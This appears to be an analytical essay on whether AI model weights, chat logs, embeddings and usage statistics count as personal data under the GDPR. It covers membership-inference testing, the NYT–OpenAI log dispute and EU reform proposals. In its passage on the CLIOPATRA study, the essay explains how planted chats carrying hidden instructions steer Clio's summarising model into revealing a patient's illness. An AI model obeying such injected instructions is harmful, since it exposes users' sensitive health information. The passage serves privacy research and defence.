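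Such a test needs a realistic number of queries even when it is used only as evidence about the service. Brännvall and colleagues cite campaigns to copy a commercial model in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts were used for more than 16 million exchanges. A test that assumes one user with one account could miss information that an attacker operating on that scale would obtain. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have already bypassed the safeguards of deployed commercial models and extracted training text on a large scale.

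Removing someone's data after training changes the weights, but how well this shows that the data's influence is gone depends on the method. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model, or the part of it that saw the data, without that data. The new weights cannot depend on what the developer removed, so the model necessarily passes the EDPB's comparison between a version with the person's data and one without it. This holds only if the developer finds all of the person's data, since a missed copy would still influence the new model.

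Approximate unlearning, which only adjusts the existing weights, needs a test to show that it worked, and the standard tests are too easy to pass. According to research that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attacker who adapts the attack to each record does considerably better than those tests indicate. With two recent methods, removing some records also increased the leakage from more than half of the remaining records.

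Even exact removal of some people's records can expose other people. In one experiment, researchers removed the 10% of records most exposed to membership inference and retrained the model from scratch. Some records that had been safe became exposed, probably because they were now the most unusual ones left. One person's erasure request can therefore make an earlier test result out of date for someone else.

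### What a failed attack shows

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence that a model does not reveal individuals' data. Formal evidence is a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which holds against any attack if the developer implemented it correctly. Empirical evidence comes from running attacks on the model. Indirect evidence, such as documentation of how the developer trained the model, supports a judgement about the risk without measuring it.

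Their main argument is that a successful attack shows that the model leaks, unless the success came from luck or a biased test. If an attack fails, the model may be safe or the attack may be weak. In their study of an image benchmark, the same attack identified 12.9% of training records with 64 reference models and as few as 2.7% with eight, both at a 1% false positive rate. A tester with a small budget could therefore have reported a model as much safer than it was.

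A test can also be too small to detect a leak reliably. Suppose an attack wrongly flags one record in 1,000, and a tester runs it on 1,000 training records. Even if the model leaks nothing, the attack will flag one record on average. It would flag three or more by chance 8% of the time, and four or more 1.9% of the time, so the tester needs at least four flags to meet the usual 5% significance threshold.

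Brännvall and colleagues calculate a detection limit, which is the amount of leakage that would give a 95% chance of producing four flags. If the attack flags every record that leaks, the limit is about seven records in 1,000. If it flags only half of them, the limit rises to 13 or 14, and if it flags a tenth, the limit is 68. A test that reports "no leakage found" could therefore still have missed several exposed people, or dozens if the attack was poor.

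Under one proposal, testers would state the detection limit, along with the test's bias and uncertainty, as laboratories already do for drinking water or drug residues in meat. To find the limit, testers would try the method on cases where they know the answer. One way is to insert invented records, called canaries, into the training data and count how many the method finds. If it misses the canaries, its failure to find real people is weak evidence that the model holds no information about them.

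VaultGemma is an example of how a formal guarantee can make up for a test's limits. Google tested about a million passages from the training data and detected no memorisation, even counting near-matches. That result is still compatible with a memorisation rate of about three in a million. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so if the sample was representative, up to 390,000 passages could be extractable. The test alone would therefore not show that the model is anonymous, but the guarantee makes extraction on that scale much less likely.

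Validation has limits too, as Brännvall and colleagues acknowledge. An attack that works well on one model and dataset may work badly on another, and real records may not behave like canaries. A validated test also covers only current attacks, while published weights remain available to people who develop better ones. Stating a detection limit would still be a clear improvement, because a regulator could see when a reassuring result came from a test that could hardly have found anything.

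### Why an average says little about one person

A larger test doesn't solve the problem. The table gives the detection limits that Brännvall and colleagues calculate for an attack that flags every leaking record and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others.

| Training records tested | Flags needed | Detection limit (share) | Detection limit (records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.67% | 7 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.13% | 13 |
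| 100,000 | 118 | 0.036% | 36 |

The largest test can detect leakage when a much smaller share of records leak, but more people's records can leak without the test reliably detecting it. The result is statistically more precise, but the EDPB's legal test applies to every individual.

Risk also varies widely between records, which an average doesn't show. In one experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack identified 4% of all training records at a 0.1% false positive rate, but it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. Such a record might belong to someone with a rare disease or an unusual name. Brännvall and colleagues recommend that testers report results for the most vulnerable records separately.

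Even then, a result for one record is uncertain. Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA's classification of a text could change with the order of the training data and the particular model under attack. For many texts, the classification was close to random. A tester could get a more reliable answer by training many models with and without one person's data, but doing this for everyone in a large dataset is not feasible.

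Suppose a company tests its model before release, finds no significant leakage on average and deletes the training data. A customer then asks it to erase her data. The company cannot tell from the average whether the model reveals anything about her, and it no longer has the data to test again. If it had kept the test results for individual records, it could at least check whether hers was among the most exposed.

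For simple models, indirect evidence may be enough. Brännvall and colleagues describe a hospital that releases a regression model with a handful of coefficients, calculated from several thousand patients. The model performs almost as well on other patients as on those in the training data. Such a small difference suggests low risk but does not rule out a few exposed patients. For a large language model trained on web text without differential privacy, it is hard to see how any existing test could show that the likelihood of exposure is insignificant for each of the millions of people in the data. The EDPB expects the developer to document its claim that a model is anonymous, so the developer bears the consequences of lacking such a test.

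## Prompts, chat logs and usage reports

A chatbot provider stores much more than the words of a conversation. The log of an invented user, a vet, might include:

| Part of the log | Example |
|---|---|
| Account | Name, email address, payment card |
| Connection | IP address, browser, operating system |
| Time | Most weekdays at about 7 a.m., for 14 months |
| Text | "I'm the only vet on the island and my landlord wants me out" |
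| Attachments | A photo of the tenancy agreement |
| Stored memories | "Has a daughter with epilepsy" |

Stored memories are short notes about a user that some chatbots keep for later conversations. They need particular care because they combine details from months of separate chats. Even if the provider deletes the account details, anyone from the island can still recognise the vet from one sentence, and the tenancy agreement names both the vet and the landlord.

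A dataset without names can also contain connection data. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Its creators gave people free access to the models in return for permission to collect their chats. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), its largest version includes the time of each conversation, the user's country and state, technical details of the request, and a hash of the IP address. The hash lets a reader group conversations from the same address, and it may not hide the address itself. There are about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type, so a computer that tries ten million a second could hash them all in about seven minutes and find the match, unless the creators mixed in a secret key.

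### How often users reveal personal details

Several teams have measured how often people put personal details into chats. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues ran detection software and GPT-4 on 5,000 English conversations from WildChat. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella had a model check 1.24 million ChatGPT messages donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) covers another set of ChatGPT users. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic had a model rate 5,000 conversations with Claude.

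| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Queries with a detected name, organisation, address or similar detail | Over 70% |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Queries on a sensitive topic that such software does not look for | Almost 15% |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Conversations with personal data | 35% |
| Zaman and Garimella | Messages with personal information | 34.5% |
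| Tamkin and colleagues | Conversations that could identify a person, small group or organisation | About 10% |

The rates differ mainly because the teams counted different things. The 70% includes company names, characters in stories and bits of computer code that the software mistook for web addresses. But it leaves out personal details that WildChat's creators had already removed with an earlier tool. The 10% comes closest to the legal question because it counts only details that narrow the possibilities to a few people or one organisation.

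Even at a rate of 10% per conversation, a regular chatbot user's history is likely to contain such details. If each conversation independently had a 10% chance of containing them, they would appear at least once in 88% of 20-conversation histories (1 − 0.9²⁰). The donated histories in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) average 162 conversations per user.

Zaman and Garimella also excluded messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked an open-weight model to infer age bracket, gender and country from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. But it mistook half of the women for men and put nobody aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Even a correct answer, such as "a Brazilian woman aged 25 to 34", leaves millions of candidates, so these inferences do not identify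 anyone by themselves, but they can help identify a user when combined with other clues.

The life events that people describe are more revealing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) also collected donated histories, and removes names and contact details on the donor's own device. It still warns that a combination of life events can identify someone, and that no automatic method reliably removes such descriptions. The plan is therefore to give only academics access to the histories, under an agreement that bans re-identification. This caution seems justified, since AI agents have already traced published interview transcripts to named professionals.

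### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

In a copyright lawsuit in New York, The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their articles without permission. They want access to users' chat logs, partly to see how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles.

In 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI objected that the order made it abandon long-standing privacy norms. District Judge Sidney Stein denied the objections and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. OpenAI has said that its duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025.

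The publishers had first asked for 120 million conversations, but OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI drew this sample at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business, education and API customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). It then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

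OpenAI mainly argued that its proposal intruded least on users' privacy. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, warned that handing over the logs would ignore long-standing privacy standards (The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*). The publishers wanted the other conversations too, and Wang agreed that these could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. In December she refused to reconsider, saying OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and a protective order restricting use of the evidence (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)).

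Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. According to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, he found that OpenAI had cited no case law requiring the court to choose the least burdensome route for users. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected all this data. That is a fair criticism of keeping chats longer than necessary, although many users expect to find their old conversations.

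The dispute continued after OpenAI delivered the sample. The publishers say OpenAI had removed so much from it that the court called it unusable. In July 2026 they asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also allege that OpenAI had already assembled about 78 million de-identified conversations for its own use before the lawsuit. OpenAI rejects the accusations and cites the protection of its users (24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). If the allegation about the 78 million conversations is true, it weakens any claim that preparing such a sample was too much work, but it is little evidence of how safe the sample is to share. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether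 the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### How the GDPR would classify the sample

Wang weighed users' privacy against the value of the evidence, but the GDPR's definition of personal data doesn't involve that weighing. If the sample includes conversations to which the GDPR applies, their value matters only later, when a company has to justify what it does with them.

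The sample is then almost certainly personal data for OpenAI. As long as OpenAI still has the original logs, it can search them for a sentence from the sample and find the account it came from, even without a code linking the two copies. The same would be true of the 78 million conversations.

The publishers have a better case for calling the sample anonymous in their hands. They cannot see the accounts, and a random selection of conversations reveals less about each user than a full history. The protective order should also carry more weight than the terms of a dataset licence, because the parties cannot change a court order by agreement. If the order forbids attempts to identify users, the EDPB might well treat it as a legal prohibition.

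But a reader can identify someone without trying to. If 10% of the conversations originally contained identifying details, as in Anthropic's sample, that would be 2 million conversations. Software that removed every identifying detail from 98% of them would leave 40,000 that still contained some. A lawyer who opens one and finds a signed letter knows who it is about, regardless of what the order forbids. OpenAI's sample is therefore probably personal data for the publishers too, unless the redaction worked much better than this. The heavy redaction that the publishers complain about may have achieved that, but removing more text also leaves less evidence for the lawsuit.

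### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

Providers also want to know what people use chatbots for, and they publish some of the results. Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to answer such questions without having staff read the conversations. As Tamkin and colleagues describe it, Clio works in five main steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
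2. Software converts these short summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads some of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private information.
5. A model rates the privacy of each description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that it considers too revealing.

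The vet's conversation might become "the user asked how to respond to an eviction notice" and end up in a cluster called "Advise on tenancy disputes".

In Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, the share with private information fell from about 10% in the raw text to 1.5% in the summaries and zero in the cluster descriptions. The zero rests on few descriptions, only about 50 if clusters averaged 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assume when estimating costs. Finding no private information in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

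Clio's clusters can be anonymous to the public, but the GDPR still covers Anthropic's work to produce them. Reading personal data with software counts as processing, and some authorised staff can open the conversations behind a cluster. The same applies to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which used automated classifiers without human review but linked survey answers to people's usage through a user identifier.

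### Planting chats to expose a patient

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* how an outsider could exploit Clio's minimum cluster size to attack a user's privacy. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 WildChat conversations and tried to identify the illness in each of 100 invented medical chats. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases.

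The minimum cluster size is meant to hide the patient among other people, but the attacker can write all the other chats. If the minimum is 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 that repeat the known details, so that Clio is likely to group them with the patient's chat. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions telling the summarising model to mention the disease. If the patient's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description. Otherwise, Clio discards the cluster.

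When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker found the right disease for 34% of patients, compared with 22% by guessing from the known details. A cautious version of the attack, which answered only when a description revealed a disease, is the more serious threat because the attacker knows which answers to trust. It answered for 17% of patients with Claude models and was right every time. With Alibaba's Qwen models, it answered for 65% and was right 98.4% of the time.

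In a further test with five known symptoms, the automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease. It gave more than half of them the top score, often because they contained no names. Tamkin and colleagues had found the check 98% accurate on examples to which they had added invented private details. It evidently does much worse when age, gender and symptoms together point to someone.

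Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't announce the period a study covers until afterwards, and that planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn about a study in advance, and that malicious users already send chatbots huge numbers of messages.

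Random sampling is Anthropic's strongest argument. Suppose a study includes one conversation in every 1,000. The attacker must send about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, which a large network of fake accounts could manage. But the patient's own chat has only a one-in-1,000 chance of inclusion, however many chats the attacker plants. When Annamalai and colleagues enlarged their dataset to 100,000 conversations and used Claude models, the cautious attack worked for 2% of patients. Multiplying the two rates gives the attack about a one-in-50,000 chance of working on a chosen patient.

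The risk would be much higher in a study of a narrow topic. Clio can filter conversations by subject before analysing them, and a study of every chat about a rare disease would certainly include the patient.

Anthropic has also had outside specialists test whether users can be identified from its published clusters. In 2026, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights and received only clusters and counts. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

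The audit is unusually relevant to the legal test because it applied the EDPB's three draft criteria. But it assumed an attacker who works only from published data, so it did not test planted chats. Anthropic also accepts that readers can sometimes recover a hidden count. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining one must be "high". That isolates a conversation without revealing whose it is, which calls for further analysis under the EDPB's draft.

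### Fixed labels and added noise

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use restricted the models' output more. According to Annamalai and colleagues, software first removed personal details, and five classifiers then sorted the conversations into fixed categories. OpenAI published only results that covered at least 100 users. A fixed label such as "health advice" cannot reveal a patient's diagnosis the way a written description can. But an attacker with 99 accounts could use them all to add conversations to a rare category. If a figure for that category then appeared, the attacker would know that someone else was in it. Annamalai and colleagues outline this kind of attack but did not carry it out.

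Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an output. The software adds noise when it forms the clusters and again when it counts their members. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the top keywords, not the conversations or their summaries, so hidden instructions in a planted chat cannot reach it.

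This protection removes a lot of detail. With the weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics that a simplified version of Clio found. With the strongest, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at the strongest setting, the combined ε, including the keyword list, is 5, which is a weak worst-case guarantee. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is far weaker for someone who has had dozens.

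In practice, Urania resisted the planted chats better than the worst case suggests. At ε = 25, a very weak privacy guarantee, the cautious attack was right 48% of the time with Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, it was right 65% of the time with Claude and 100% with Qwen. Kairouz helped design both Urania and the attack, but the result is what one would expect from the mathematics. Google has since used Urania to study requests for AI images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

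### Whether stored embeddings can be anonymous

Clio uses embeddings to group summaries, and many chatbots use them to search past conversations and uploaded files. A company might delete the text, keep only the embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and call them anonymous.

That would be hard to defend, since other models can often recover the text. Exact recovery is probably harder for long passages than for the short prompts that Elaasar and Lopes tested. But search systems usually split documents into pieces before embedding them, and an attacker needs only the piece with the diagnosis.

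An attacker who can guess most of a sentence may not need a recovery method. The same text normally produces the same embedding, so the attacker can embed guesses such as "Maria Okafor has diabetes" and "Maria Okafor has asthma" and see which comes closest to the stored embedding. This resembles the attack on hashed phone numbers, except that a near match can also be informative.

An embedding store is therefore personal data for a provider that has the embedding model and stored text about identifiable people. A recipient who gets only the numbers, and cannot identify or use the model that made them, has a stronger argument that they are not personal data. Few recipients will be in that position, because many embedding models are free to download or available to any paying customer. The safest approach is to anonymize the text before embedding it. An embedding of "the user asked how to respond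 to an eviction notice" cannot reveal the name of an island, because the sentence doesn't contain one. If a user asks for erasure, the provider should delete the embeddings along with the text.

### When logs become training data

Normally, only the user and a few employees can read a stored chat log, but if a model is trained on the log and memorises part of it, anyone who can query the model may be able to extract that part.

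Chat histories also make memorisation more likely, because a user may paste the same signature, address or API key into dozens of conversations, and models tend to retain repeated, unusual text. Removing duplicates and personal details before training reduces the risk, but the training set is still not anonymous for a provider that can match the text to its original logs.

The provider needs a legal ground for this new use, and answering a user's question does not automatically justify training on it. Providers often ask users for permission or let them refuse. In 2024 Anthropic said it did not train its generative models on users' conversations by default, and its 2026 study of coding sessions covered users who had opted in to such use. But a user who agrees to training can't consent for other people mentioned in the conversation, such as a sister, landlord or patient. Those people usually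 do not know that the log exists, so the provider needs another legal ground for using their data.

If a provider acting as a processor for a business customer decides to train its own general model on the customer's chats, it becomes a controller for that use.

Training on conversations also makes deletion harder. Before training, a provider can erase a conversation by deleting its text, embeddings, memories and backups. After training, it also has to consider whether the weights still contain anything about the person. A provider can avoid some of these cases with little effort by waiting before it uses new chats and checking for deletion requests just before training starts.

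## Proposals to change or grade the test

Weights, embeddings, de-identified chats and even published totals can be personal data for somebody. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova predicted an outcome like this in *The law of everything* (2018). Her example was Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven where sensors helped the city study and reduce violence. Purtova argued that even the project's weather data could be personal data, because the project aimed to predict and influence how people in the street behaved, and other sensors could help identify them.

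She expected practically all information to meet the definition as sensors spread and more decisions relied on data. Every holder would then owe the GDPR's full set of duties, which nobody could perform or enforce at that scale. Rather than narrow the definition, she proposed that legal protection no longer depend on whether information is personal data, and that the law provide remedies for "information-induced harms", whatever kind of information caused them.

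Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) uses her phrase to criticize the data protection authorities. It blames them for interpreting the GDPR so broadly that it became a "law of everything", and expects them to read any new exemptions narrowly.

The usual objection to narrowing the definition is that companies could easily evade it. If the law covered only data with names, an advertising company that follows people by device codes would have no duties to them under it, and other companies would switch to codes. The CJEU made the related point in *Nowak* that an exam script outside the definition would lose every safeguard.

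Purtova's "everything" is an exaggeration, because information must also concern an identifiable person, and readings from a rain gauge on an empty hillside identify nobody. It is closer to the truth for the text that language models learn from. Her point about the duties is harder to answer. The GDPR adjusts some of them to the risk, and under Article 11, a controller that can show it cannot identify someone generally does not have to grant that person's requests for access or erasure unless they supply the information needed to identify them. But the controller still needs a legal ground for everything it does with the data.

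### The Commission's text

One way to shrink the law's reach is to write the holder's perspective into the definition. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, presents its changes to EU digital law as "technical amendments". Three of the sentences it would add to Article 4(1) of the GDPR are more than that. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June, reproduces them:

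- Information is not personal for everyone "merely because another entity can identify that natural person".
- It is not personal for an entity that cannot identify the person by means which that entity is reasonably likely to use.
- It does not become personal for that entity just because someone who might receive it later could reasonably identify the person.

The first two sentences stay fairly close to *EDPS v SRB*, in which the CJEU accepted that pseudonymised data can be anonymous for a recipient. The third departs from the Scania ruling, under which vehicle numbers could be personal data "indirectly" for a manufacturer because its customers could trace the owners. *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, reads the third sentence the same way. On this reading, if a company that cannot identify anyone passes data to one that can, the data is personal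 only for the second company.

A new Article 41a would let the Commission adopt implementing acts specifying when pseudonymised data stops being personal "for certain entities". Implementing acts are binding rules that the Commission adopts with a committee of national representatives. The Commission would assess the available techniques and develop criteria for judging the re-identification risk from "typical recipients". A company could cite its compliance with these criteria as evidence that nobody can re-identify its data.

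With such criteria, a small developer would need much less legal advice. But criteria based on a typical recipient would be unreliable for an unusual one, such as an insurer that already has the patients' names. They would also need frequent revision, because models keep getting better at identifying people from text.

### Objections from the authorities and the governments

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed the new definition in a joint opinion in February 2026. They were concerned about its effect on pseudonymised data. White reported that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". They also objected to Article 41a, because deciding what is no longer personal data determines where the GDPR applies.

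EU governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, had come to oppose the definition by the same month. The campaign group European Digital Rights welcomed this in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), but warned that other changes in the draft could still affect how safeguards work in practice.

The Council's presidency explained its reasons in a June note to the governments, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026). It accepted that a "subjective definition" could relieve companies of various duties, but said that whether data is personal would then depend on the "specific capabilities and organisational arrangements of a particular entity". The presidency thought this would fragment the application of the GDPR and make supervision considerably more complex.

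The objection is weaker than it looks, because whether data is personal already depends on who holds it under the CJEU's case law, and the same is true under the text the Council later adopted. An authority investigating an independent developer has to examine that developer's capabilities either way. The Council and the Commission disagree about three narrower matters: onward transfers, processors, and who writes the guidance.

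### The Council's Article 25a

The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises its new Article 25a on pseudonymised data. Under this article, the data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. If the third party passes it to someone who can, that again counts as processing personal data. The GDPR always applies to processors, and the EDPB is to explain how companies should pseudonymise and anonymise data.

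The June draft, where the article was numbered 29a, covers cases where a recipient passes the data on to a third party. If "it cannot be ruled out" that the third party has or can obtain reasonable means of identification, "both the transmission of the data to this third party and the subsequent processing" concern an identifiable person. The presidency had added this paragraph only days earlier to clarify how such transfers are treated.

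The June draft also replaced the Commission's implementing acts with an EDPB opinion, issued after a public consultation. According to the presidency's note, such an opinion does not bind companies or national authorities, but it may lead to a binding EDPB decision in a particular case. Companies would get less certainty than from the Commission's criteria, but the body that helps decide where a fundamental right applies would be independent of the EU's executive.

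None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany reportedly objected to weak protection for trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, among other things, but not to the definition. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations cannot start before then.

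### One set of hospital records under three rules

The texts give different results for the 60,000 coded discharge records that a hospital sends to an AI developer. As before, the developer cannot identify the patients and has no lawful way to get the hospital's key. The table gives the status of the records under each text, using the EDPB's draft guidelines to interpret current law.

| What the developer does | Current law | Commission's text | Council's text |
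|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model and shares nothing | Probably not personal for the developer | Not personal for the developer | Not personal for the developer, if safeguards prevent identification |
| Gives the records to an insurer that can identify patients | Personal for the insurer, for the transfer and indirectly for the developer | Personal for the insurer only | Personal for the insurer and for the transfer |
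| Plans from the start to sell them to insurers | Probably personal from the start | Not personal for the developer | Unclear until the sale |
| Works only on the hospital's instructions | Personal | Unclear, as the text has no exception for processors | Personal |

Rudl says the Commission's plan would take pseudonymised data out of the GDPR. That overstates its effect, because the hospital would keep all its duties under any of the three. The outcome for the developer that keeps the records to itself would also be much the same under each.

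The second row matters most to the patients. Under the Commission's text, the developer could sell the records without a legal ground and without checking how the insurer intends to use them. An insurer in the EU would still have to justify its own use and inform the patients. An insurer in a country without comparable law might have no duties to them, and the GDPR's limits on sending personal data abroad would not apply to the developer, because the records are not personal data for the developer.

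The Council's rule seems better on this point because the developer is the last party that can refuse the transfer before the patients become identifiable. Supporters of the Commission's position can answer that a duty should fall on the party that can identify people, because a developer cannot inspect its customers' databases. Few sellers could meet the "cannot be ruled out" standard if it were taken literally, but a seller that knows too little about its buyer can ask questions or remove more detail.

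The third row shows a gap in the Council's text, which attaches the duties to the transfer but does not settle whether the records are personal data during the years of training before the transfer. The EDPB's draft covers that period by counting a likely transfer as one of the developer's own means of identifying people. A court could still reach the same result under the unchanged definition.

### What the new texts would mean for weights and logs

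The choice between the three texts makes little difference for a chatbot provider's own logs, because the provider has the accounts and can identify its users under all three. The choice would matter when the provider shares a de-identified sample with an outside laboratory that later passes it on.

The Commission's text is harder to apply to model weights. A developer can usually extract a memorised name and address as easily as a user can, so it could not call that information anonymous under the text. But when a model completes a hospital letter for a patient's sister, the developer does not know whom the letter is about. Under the Commission's third sentence, the developer could argue that the sister's ability to identify the patient does not make the information personal data for the developer, even if it had published the weights for anyone to download.

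Other parts of the Omnibus weaken the claim that weights never contain personal data. The June draft would let sensitive data, such as health information, remain in AI systems only if it is there incidentally. A developer that finds such data in its training sets "or in the AI system or AI model" would have to remove it or, if that would mean rebuilding the model, keep it out of the model's outputs. This rule makes sense only if a model can contain personal data, which the Hamburg data protection commissioner denies for language models.

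The Council also wants to change the rules for data that counts as personal. Its proposed Article 88bis would state that developers can rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make such processing automatically lawful. Cornelißen reads it more cautiously, since the balancing of interests and the right to object would remain. If noyb is right about how companies and courts would use the article, AI developers would gain much less from proving that their data is anonymous, and the definition of personal data would matter less.

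### Three grades instead of two

The Omnibus texts change whose knowledge counts but keep a yes-or-no answer. Paul Schwartz and Daniel Solove proposed a third answer in *The PII Problem* (2011), an article about American law, which uses the term "personally identifiable information" (PII). They distinguished information by the risk of identification:

- Identified information singles out a specific person, or carries a substantial risk of doing so. All the usual duties apply, including limits on collection, use and disclosure, and rights to notice, access and correction.
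- Identifiable information could be traced to someone, but this is not a significantly probable event. The holder has to keep it secure and accurate and be open about its processing systems.
- Non-identifiable information carries only a remote risk, and no duties apply.

Schwartz and Solove left access and correction out of the middle grade because a company can't show people their records without first working out whose records they are. A law that requires access therefore makes the company collect names it would otherwise not need. Article 11 of the GDPR avoids the same problem, but Schwartz and Solove would also lift the limits on how the company uses the data.

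Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Kelsey Finch divided the scale more finely in *Shades of Gray* (2016). They classified data by its direct identifiers, such as names, its indirect identifiers, such as birth dates, and the safeguards around it, including access controls and contracts. Their spectrum runs from explicitly personal data through several kinds of pseudonymous and de-identified data to aggregated anonymous data. The same coded table is classified differently when its holder restricts access to it and binds its users by contract. This vocabulary is useful and fits the EDPB's contextual procedure, which also considers who can access the data. *Shades of Gray* gives much less detail about which duties belong to each grade.

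More grades create more boundaries to argue about, but a mistake harms people less. If a company wrongly puts coded hospital records in the middle grade, it still has to secure them, whereas a company that wrongly calls them anonymous under the GDPR has no duties to the patients until someone proves it wrong.

### Laws that already have a middle category

The US health privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) binds most American hospitals and health insurers and gives them two ways to de-identify data. In the first, a qualified expert finds that the risk of an expected recipient identifying someone is "very small" and documents the analysis. In the second, called the safe harbor, the hospital or insurer removes 18 types of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. HIPAA no longer applies to data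 de-identified in either way.

The safe harbor permits the year of an event but not the exact date. It also permits the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. If people are spread evenly, as in the imaginary country, an area of 20,000 has an average of 125 people for each combination of sex and birth year (20,000/160). With full birth dates the average would be 0.34, so the ban on exact dates provides most of the protection.

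Fixed lists are less helpful for text. The last of the 18 types is any other unique identifying characteristic, and official guidance gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "current President of State University". By that reasoning, "the only vet on the island" would also have to be removed. A person or software has to recognise such phrases, so the safe harbor can't be applied to clinical notes as a mechanical checklist.

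A model that predicts readmissions also needs the number of days between visits, which can't be calculated from years alone. A hospital could ask an expert to approve a version of the data with shifted dates, or it could use HIPAA's existing middle category, the limited data set, which keeps dates and full ZIP codes but leaves out names, contact details and other direct identifiers.

Other laws have created their own middle categories. California's Consumer Privacy Act sets conditions for calling data "deidentified", and Japan and South Korea have special classes of processed data.

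| Category | What the holder gains | What the holder must still do |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA: limited data set | Can share it for research, public health or health care operations without patients' authorisation | Have the recipient agree not to identify or contact patients |
| California: deidentified information | Falls outside the definition of personal information | Take reasonable measures against re-identification, publicly promise not to attempt it, and bind recipients by contract |
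| Japan: pseudonymously processed information | Can use it for new purposes, with no duty to report leaks or answer access requests | Not identify anyone, and generally not give it to third parties |
| Japan: anonymously processed information | Can share it without consent | Follow official processing standards, publish the types of data it contains, and not identify anyone |
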